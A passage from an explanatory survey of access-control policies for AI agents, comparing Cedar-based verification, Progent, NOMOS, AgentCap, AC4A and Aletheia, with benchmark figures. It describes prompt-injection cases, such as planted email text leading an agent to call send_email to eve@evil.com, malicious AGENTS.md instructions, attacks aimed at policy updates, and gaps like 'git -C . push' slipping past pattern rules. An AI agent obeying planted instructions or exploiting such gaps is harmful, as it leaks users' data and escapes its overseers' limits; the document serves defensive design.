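- A rule permits refunds if the customer's tier is both Gold and Platinum. No customer can have both, so the rule permits nothing. The author meant "or".
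- A rule permits a bulk discount if the order has at least 100 items or fewer than 100. Every order qualifies.
- One rule permits refunds under $100 for Gold customers, and another forbids refunds under $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. Every refund under $100 is also under $500, so the permit rule has no effect.

The third fault also occurs in the git example, where the rule denying all pushes cancels the exception for `docs`. A similar check on Claude Code's rules could warn the developer about it.

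Cedar's tools can also compare a policy before and after an edit, which helps with the hardest of the three tests. In an example from AWS, a rule permits a discount on orders of at least 50 items unless they include a limited-edition product. The edit limits this exception to orders of more than 200 items. Limited-edition orders of 50 to 200 items now qualify for the discount, even though adding a condition makes the rule look stricter. The analysis labels the discount rules "More permissive" and the unchanged refund rules "Equivalent". The example shows how easily someone could misjudge an edit, although AWS says that auditors without a technical background can understand rules like these. Progent, a research system for agent permissions, also uses a solver to check policy updates.

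The gateway also shows part of a policy's effective permissions. When it sends the agent a list of tools, it omits any that the policy would refuse whatever their arguments. A developer who requests the same list can see which tools remain, though the gateway may still refuse most calls to them. Developers can also run a new rule in a log-only mode, which records what the rule would decide on real calls without enforcing it.

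### Letting a model write the policy

AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* describes a feature that turns plain English into Cedar policies. One example allows a user called refund-agent to process refunds of less than $500. A model writes the rule, and Cedar's tools check it for general faults. If the model wrote 5,000 instead of 500, the rule would probably pass those checks, because it would still permit some refunds and refuse others.

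AutoCedar, which Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) present in a paper of the same name, instead checks a policy against a description of what it should do:

1. A model breaks the written requirements into small conditions, each linked to the sentence it came from. A reviewer, who may be a person or another model, approves or rejects each one.
2. From the approved conditions, AutoCedar calculates "floors", which contain requests the policy must allow, and "ceilings", which limit what it may allow.
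3. A model drafts the policy, and Cedar's solver checks that it allows everything in the floors and nothing beyond the ceilings.
4. If a check fails, the model receives an example of a wrongly decided request and an instruction to tighten or loosen the policy. It tries again, up to 20 times by default, and can't change the floors or ceilings.

In one example, a musician shares an album. Band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. Vatsa and colleagues removed the embargo rule from a correct policy by hand. The solver then returned a request in which the producer downloads an embargoed track, and the model received feedback to tighten the policy.

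On a benchmark of 221 tasks that supplied the floors and ceilings, AutoCedar produced a policy that passed every check on every task with each of two models. That result shows that the drafting loop works, but not that AutoCedar can work out the right target from written requirements. Two other tests covered that step, comparing AutoCedar with the same model writing Cedar directly:

| Test | AutoCedar | Model alone |
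|---|---|---|
| Policies that match a reference policy exactly | 178 of 200 | 132 of 200 |
| Correct decisions on requests from three sets of requirements | 268 of 316 | 109 of 316 |

Of the 200 attempts in the first test, three didn't finish and 19 produced a policy that passed its own checks but didn't match the reference policy. In all 19, the floors or ceilings were wrong. In 17 of them, the floors required the policy to allow something the reference policy refused. The solver checked against those floors, so it certified policies that granted too much access.

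AutoCedar's reliability thus depends on the reviewer, and Vatsa and colleagues haven't yet tested how well people do this job. In their study, 14 people compared policies from both methods on particular requests and chose AutoCedar's in 82 of 98 answers, but this measured preference, not whether people could predict a policy's decisions. The reference test may also overstate AutoCedar's performance, because a model wrote the test's requirements from structured specifications, which made them more explicit than real documents.

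### What a proof leaves out

Cedar's analysis covers which calls the rules allow, but not what a tool does when it is called. If the push tool also starts a deployment, a proof that the agent can push only to `docs` doesn't cover the deployment.

Some facts in a call also come from the model. In AWS's discount example, the customer's tier comes from a login token that the model can't alter, but the model supplies the order quantity and product types. If the model leaves "limited_edition" out of the product types, the rule permits the discount. The proof is still correct, because it concerns only what the call contains. The tool itself would have to look up the product to catch the omission.

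Shell commands are hard to analyze for the same reason they are hard to match. Cedar can compare text with a wildcard pattern, so an author could forbid every command that begins with `git push`, and a solver could prove that no such command gets through. But `git -C . push` also pushes, and the solver's formula doesn't describe what git does. Someone would first have to translate Claude Code's own rules into logic, including its special cases for programs such as `find`.

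Plain Cedar also evaluates each request separately, so it can't limit how many refunds an agent issues. AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can take earlier calls into account. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reported the release in August. In an example from AWS's *Temporal policies*, an agent may sell shares only if someone approved the same sale within the previous hour. Rules can also limit how often a call runs or keep a running total below a threshold, but only within one session. The caller chooses the session's identifier, so starting a new session resets the count.

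Dogwood also makes policies harder to predict. AWS's *Policy authoring guide* describes conditions based on a score that a safety filter calculates during the call, such as the likelihood of a prompt attack. A reader can see the threshold in the rule but can't tell from the rule which calls will exceed it.

AgentCore's policy also applies only to calls that pass through its gateway, so a proof about refunds doesn't cover an agent that can reach the refund service by another route.

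## Should each task get its own permissions?

A standing policy has to suit every task an agent might receive, so its author tends to write broad rules and then exceptions to them. A policy for one task can be much shorter. To fix a failing test, an agent needs to read the project, edit its files and run `npm test`. An allow-list of three rules covers that, and with no deny rules, no rule can override another.

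Organisations rarely give employees separate permissions for each task. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), they settled for permissions based on job roles because nobody could reset each employee's access that often. An agent receives its task as text, so software can choose the permissions when the work begins. But the request may not mention everything the task requires, and a missing permission stops the work.

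*ActGov* (2026), a system in which a model learns policies from sample tasks and attacks, shows how badly a policy can fit tasks it wasn't made for. The test agent completed 76.7% of a set of tasks with no policy, 60.0% under a policy based on similar tasks, and 10.0% under one based on a different collection of tasks. The two collections use partly different tools, so this is a harsher change than most standing policies face.

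### How Progent builds a policy during a task

In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) have a model write the allow-list. Their program, also called Progent, sits between the agent and its tools. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on its arguments. Progent blocks any call that no rule matches.

In one example, a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in an email from alice@gmail.com with the subject "TODOs for the week". Nobody can tell from this request which tools the task will need.

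1. A model reads the request and drafts a policy with one rule, which allows `search_emails` for that sender and subject.
2. The agent finds the email, which asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes adding `read_emails`, `get_slack_info` and `send_slack_msg`. The agent could then do more than before, so Progent holds the change for approval.
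3. After approval, the agent looks up the user's Slack name, `alice`. The model proposes limiting `send_slack_msg` to messages for `alice`. This only removes permissions, so Progent applies it at once.
4. The agent reads the 20 most recent emails. One contains planted text telling it to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com. If this text misleads the model that updates the policy, the model may propose adding `send_email`, but that change would need approval.
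5. The agent itself follows the planted text and calls `send_email`. No rule matches, so Progent blocks the call and tells the agent to continue with the user's task in another way.
6. The agent posts the summary to `alice`, which the policy allows.

Progent calls a change a narrowing if the new policy allows nothing that the old one refused. Every other change is an expansion. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, then

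$$P \to P' \text{ is a narrowing} \iff A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

A change that removes nine permissions and adds one is an expansion, because it allows something the old policy didn't. A solver compares the two policies, as in Cedar's analysis tools, so planted text can't persuade a model to label an expansion as a narrowing. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only stay the same or shrink.

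This guarantee covers changes to the policy but not the first draft, which takes effect without review unless the user asks to see it. It also doesn't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls. For instance, planted text could lead the agent to recommend the attacker's product.

### How Progent's rules interact

Within one policy, Progent checks forbid rules before allow rules, so a call that matches both is forbidden. An organisation, developer or user can also write a fixed policy by hand that applies to every task, which Shi and colleagues call a generic policy. Progent checks the generic policy first, and uses the task's policy only for calls that the generic policy neither allows nor forbids.

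| Generic policy | Task policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| forbids the call | allows it | blocked |
| allows the call | forbids it | runs |
| has no matching rule | allows it | runs |
| has no matching rule | forbids it or has no matching rule | blocked |

In the second row, a task policy cannot take away `read_emails` if the generic policy allows it, even though forbid rules override allow rules within a single policy.

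Shi and colleagues also state that the combined policy never allows more than the generic policy does alone. But in the third row, their procedure allows a call that no generic rule matches, which the generic policy alone would block. The procedure does guarantee that a task policy can't reverse a generic rule's decision.

### What the tests found

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two sets of simulated attacks. The first, AgentDojo, has 97 ordinary tasks involving banking, Slack, travel and office work. Testers plant instructions in the data that the agent's tools return, and an attack succeeds if the agent does what the attacker wanted. The second, Agent Security Bench (ASB), has ten types of agent and five styles of planted instruction. Its attacks are meant to get the agent to use malicious tools, many of which resemble legitimate ones.

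The agent ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, which also wrote the policies. For AgentDojo, a generic policy also allowed tools that only read non-sensitive data. The test automatically approved every expansion of permissions, to simulate a user who accepts everything.

| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |

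The test approved every expansion, so distinguishing expansion from narrowing couldn't have blocked anything. The low figures therefore reflect how rarely the drafting model proposed a permission that an attacker could use. On AgentDojo, the first draft reduced attack success to 2.5% without any later updates. When Shi and colleagues simulated a careful user, who refused unrestricted payments and malicious recipients, no attack succeeded.

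Only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo were expansions. This percentage doesn't show how many approvals a typical task would need, because proposals that leave the policy unchanged also count as narrowings.

In an earlier round of the same team's tests, Progent slightly reduced the share of tasks the agent completed without attacks, from 79.4% to 76.3% on AgentDojo and from 72.5% to 71.0% on ASB. Under attack on AgentDojo, the agent completed more of the user's tasks with Progent (61.2%) than without it (53.4%), probably because the attacker's tasks no longer distracted it. Progent increased the average time per task from 4.5 to 13.3 seconds, nearly all of it due to the model calls that drafted and updated the policy.

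Other researchers measured a larger drop in completed tasks. In *AGENTCAP*, Suresh and Gao (2026) ran Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without attacks, the agent completed 68.0% of tasks, about 13 percentage points fewer than with no protection. They found that the drafted rules often limited arguments to the values the model had expected, and so blocked legitimate calls with other values. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a smaller open model on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Progent cut attack success from 46.5% to 5.6%, but completed tasks fell from 79.2% to 62.5%. Both teams were comparing Progent with their own systems, and the second comparison covered only 16 tasks, but both found that the agent completed fewer tasks with Progent.

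AgentDojo may also be an easy test for Progent. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan because of something it finds. They built a benchmark, also called AgentDyn, in which all 60 tasks require this. Its tasks take about seven steps on average and give the agent about 33 tools, compared with 3.5 steps and 20 tools in AgentDojo. Progent completed a much smaller share of tasks on AgentDyn, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of writing accurate policies for so many tools.

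### When the request leaves out the important fact

Yu and colleagues found that 12 of the 16 attacks that got past Progent in their test involved just two requests. One asked the agent to pay a bill "like last month", and the other asked it to pay the bill in a named file. Neither request included the account number, so a policy drafted from the request couldn't specify which account should receive the money, and the attacker's account passed the check.

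NOMOS instead turns an organisation's written policy into one fixed set of rules for all tasks. For the banking tasks, one rule allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or that appear in the transaction history. With this rule in place, the agent never paid the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 attacked runs it sent an unwanted payment to someone the user had paid before, which the rule permits.

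The fixed rule also refused a legitimate payment because the account number appeared only in the bill file. The agent completed 70.8% of tasks without attacks under NOMOS and 62.5% under Progent, but with 16 tasks this difference could be due to chance. The attack results are more informative because they show that a standing rule can use information missing from a single request, such as past payments.

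### Permissions on resources

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) lets the user choose permissions and attaches them to resources instead of tools. An application arranges its resources in a hierarchy, so a calendar might be divided into years, months and days. A permission combines a place in the hierarchy with an action, such as reading June 2026. The same permission applies whether the agent calls the calendar through a tool or opens it in a browser, where AC4A hides the parts of the page that the agent may not see.

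In the AC4A demonstration, an agent books a flight. The user lets the agent read the calendar for June 2026, but AC4A blocks it from reading July or adding an event in June. The user later lets it read all flights and book one particular flight, but AC4A blocks it from reading the user's credit card until the user allows that too.

A user could follow these permissions without knowing the names of any tools. However, each application's developers have to specify which resources every call accesses, and a mistake could allow more than the user agreed to. AC4A also can't yet express some simple limits, such as allowing only purchases under $200.

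AC4A has only allow permissions, but overlapping ones can still mislead the user. Suppose a user lets the agent read October 2026 and later lets it read the whole year. If the user then removes the October permission, the agent can still read October. AC4A warns about the redundancy only if the user adds the narrower permission second. AC4A permissions also last until someone removes them, so a permission that a user grants for one task remains available in the next.

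Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A on the flight booking and a game of tic-tac-toe. They did not measure how many attacks it stops or how many tasks it blocks.

### Permissions that expire

Suresh and Gao's system, AgentCap, keeps one standing policy but gives the agent permission for each call separately. The agent states a purpose for the call, and AgentCap checks the call against the policy. If the call passes, AgentCap issues a signed token for that action, and a second program verifies the token before running the tool.

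In the banking policy, a token for `send_money` lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. To get it, the agent must state a purpose from an approved list and already hold a token for checking the balance. The recipient must also come from a trusted source, such as the user's request, so an account number that appears only in planted text fails the check. The policy can also forbid pairs of permissions in the same session, such as one that reads sensitive data and one that sends external messages.

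| Test | Model | Attack success without and with AgentCap | Change in completed tasks, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.6% and 5.1% | 3.1 points lower |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% and 0% | 7.2 points lower |
| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.2% and 8.6% | 11.7 points lower |
| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 12.0% and 0% | 5.9 points lower |

InjecAgent is another benchmark of planted instructions, with simpler tasks. Suresh and Gao ran each test once. They finalized their policies before testing, but wrote them by hand after reading the descriptions of the benchmark's tasks. A company writing a policy for unknown future tasks would probably do worse.

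Expiring tokens prevent permissions from piling up, but they don't make the policy easier to read. AgentCap's decisions also depend on a trust score, which starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after each refusal or suspicious result. The example rule for `send_money` requires a score of at least 0.8. With the default settings, one refused call lowers the score to 0.56, and the agent would need about 79 normal results before it could make a payment again. Someone reading the rule would see the threshold but not the agent's current score.

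AgentCap has a tool that checks a policy for conflicts before use. In a customer-service policy, the tool found that the agent could never get permission to delete a customer record, because one rule required it to hold a second permission and another rule prohibited holding both at once.

### Testing whether a permission is needed

Progent's drafting model predicts which permissions a task needs. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests which ones are needed by removing permissions and trying the task again. It examines instruction files in code repositories, such as AGENTS.md, which can call for access the agent shouldn't have.

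In one example, a developer asks the agent to rename a function, but the repository's instruction file also tells the agent to upload an archive to another computer. A model translates that instruction into permissions to read the archive, run the transfer program and connect to the other computer. Aletheia runs the task in a sandbox with all three permissions, then three more times, withholding a different one each time. If the renamed function still passes its tests without the connection, the task didn't need it, and Aletheia flags the instruction file as suspicious.

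Overlapping permissions complicate this test. If the agent may also read the whole folder, removing its permission to read the archive changes nothing, and a successful run proves nothing about whether it needed the archive. Aletheia therefore counts a result only if the removal reduces what the agent can do. If $C$ is the full set-up and $C^{-p}$ is the set-up without permission $p$, then

$$p \text{ is unnecessary} \iff \text{both runs pass} \ \text{and} \ A(C^{-p}) \subsetneq A(C)$$

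Two permissions can each be unnecessary even when the agent needs one of them. For example, an agent with two editing tools can still rename a function if it loses either tool, but not if it loses both. If an agent fails a task without a certain permission, that is also weak evidence that the permission is necessary, because the agent might have failed for another reason.

Aletheia flagged all 314 instruction files that contained attacks and 3 of 85 harmless ones. Checking a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average. But Shi, Chen and colleagues used one model and one task, the renaming, which needs so little access that almost any unusual request would look unnecessary. If the task had been to publish a release, some of the same access might have been essential.

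Developers could use the same method to trim the allow-list for a task that runs repeatedly, such as a nightly build. It makes less sense for a task that runs once, because the agent would have to complete the task several times to find out what it needed.

### When the drafting model is wrong

The evidence on how well models write access rules is mixed. *RAISE* (2026) tested policies for applications rather than for single agent tasks, and found that models allowed too much access more often than too little. GPT-6 Astra failed 35.7% of the checks for excessive access and 20.3% of the checks for missing access. Claude Opus 5 failed 39.6% and 12.4%, respectively.

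*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) describes how such mistakes arise. For example, a model may turn "the assigned nurse" into a rule covering every nurse. In Progent's example, the equivalent mistake would be letting the agent message anyone on Slack instead of only `alice`. A model writing rules in a single pass also made mistakes in 62.5% of the policies meant to deny access, sometimes by leaving out the deny rule entirely. A missing deny rule does less harm in a task allow-list, which already refuses everything unlisted.

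Letting a weak model update the policy can be worse than keeping its first draft. In the earlier tests by Shi, He and colleagues, updates reduced attack success on AgentDojo when GPT-4o wrote the policies, but raised it from 3.2% to 8.1% with the smaller GPT-4o mini. An attacker who knows about Progent can also target the updates. In the same tests, planted instructions to permit the attacker's tools raised attack success on banking tasks from 2.8% to 12.5%.

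Training may reduce these errors. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), a model trained to use no more access than its task needs safely completed all 1,020 test runs on kinds of tasks it hadn't seen in training. Before training, it safely completed 689, even when told to use as little access as possible.

### Whether users can judge expansions

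Users have to decide on expansions mid-task, when requests they should approve can look like ones they should refuse. In Progent's example, the agent needs three new tools because of an email, and the user should approve. Two steps later, it may request `send_email`, also because of an email, and the user should refuse. The only difference is that the user meant the agent to follow the first email and not the second, so someone who approves prompts out of habit will approve both.

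An expansion request shows the user what will change, which a prompt for a single command may not. Progent can also approve expansions automatically for tools the user trusts and ask about the rest. AC4A, by Sharma and Grossman, has a mode in which a model works out the missing permissions and asks the user to confirm them. Another mode grants them without asking. Sharma and Grossman describe this second mode as insecure because planted text could influence the model.

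### Many short policies or one long one

A task allow-list is easy to read, but an organisation may have many of them. If an agent handles 200 tasks a day and each policy goes through four versions, an auditor has 800 versions to consider for each day. Reading any one of them won't settle whether the agent could have emailed a customer list to an outsider. With a standing policy, the auditor needs to read only one document.

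A solver can do much of this work by checking each policy against the same question. Logs help too. AgentCap records the reason for each decision and puts the record's identifier in the token. But these checks and logs cover only past tasks. Because a model writes each policy, the same request may produce a different one next time, so an auditor who has read every past policy still can't predict the next one.

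None of these evaluations tested whether people understand task policies better than standing ones. The person who assigned the task probably finds a short list easier to understand, but someone responsible for the agent over a year may well find task policies harder.

### Fixed prohibitions above the task's list

A small set of fixed deny rules that no task list could override would answer part of the auditor's question. The auditor could read those rules alone to learn what the agent can never do through these tools. In Progent's example, the organisation could forbid emails to addresses outside the company. Progent would then block the message to eve@evil.com even if planted text misled the model and the user approved `send_email` for any recipient.

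In an earlier test, Shi, He and colleagues used fixed rules in this way for an agent that answers questions about patients' records. The rules forbade it to delete a database or run arbitrary database commands, which ordinary questions don't require. The attack's success rate fell to zero, and after a blocked deletion the agent could rewrite its code and still answer the question. The attack depended on the forbidden tools, so the result doesn't show whether the rules would stop an attack that used permitted ones.

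This combination brings back the problem of exceptions to deny rules. For example, the ban on outside emails would stop an agent from replying to a customer even if its task list allowed it. Fixed rules suit actions that no task should need and conditions that hold across tasks, such as NOMOS's limit on who may receive payments.

Fixed allow rules can defeat the purpose of a per-task allow-list. In Progent, a task policy can't withdraw what the generic policy allows. Similarly, in Claude Code, a developer whose settings already allow `Bash(*)` gains almost nothing from writing a short allow-list for each task.
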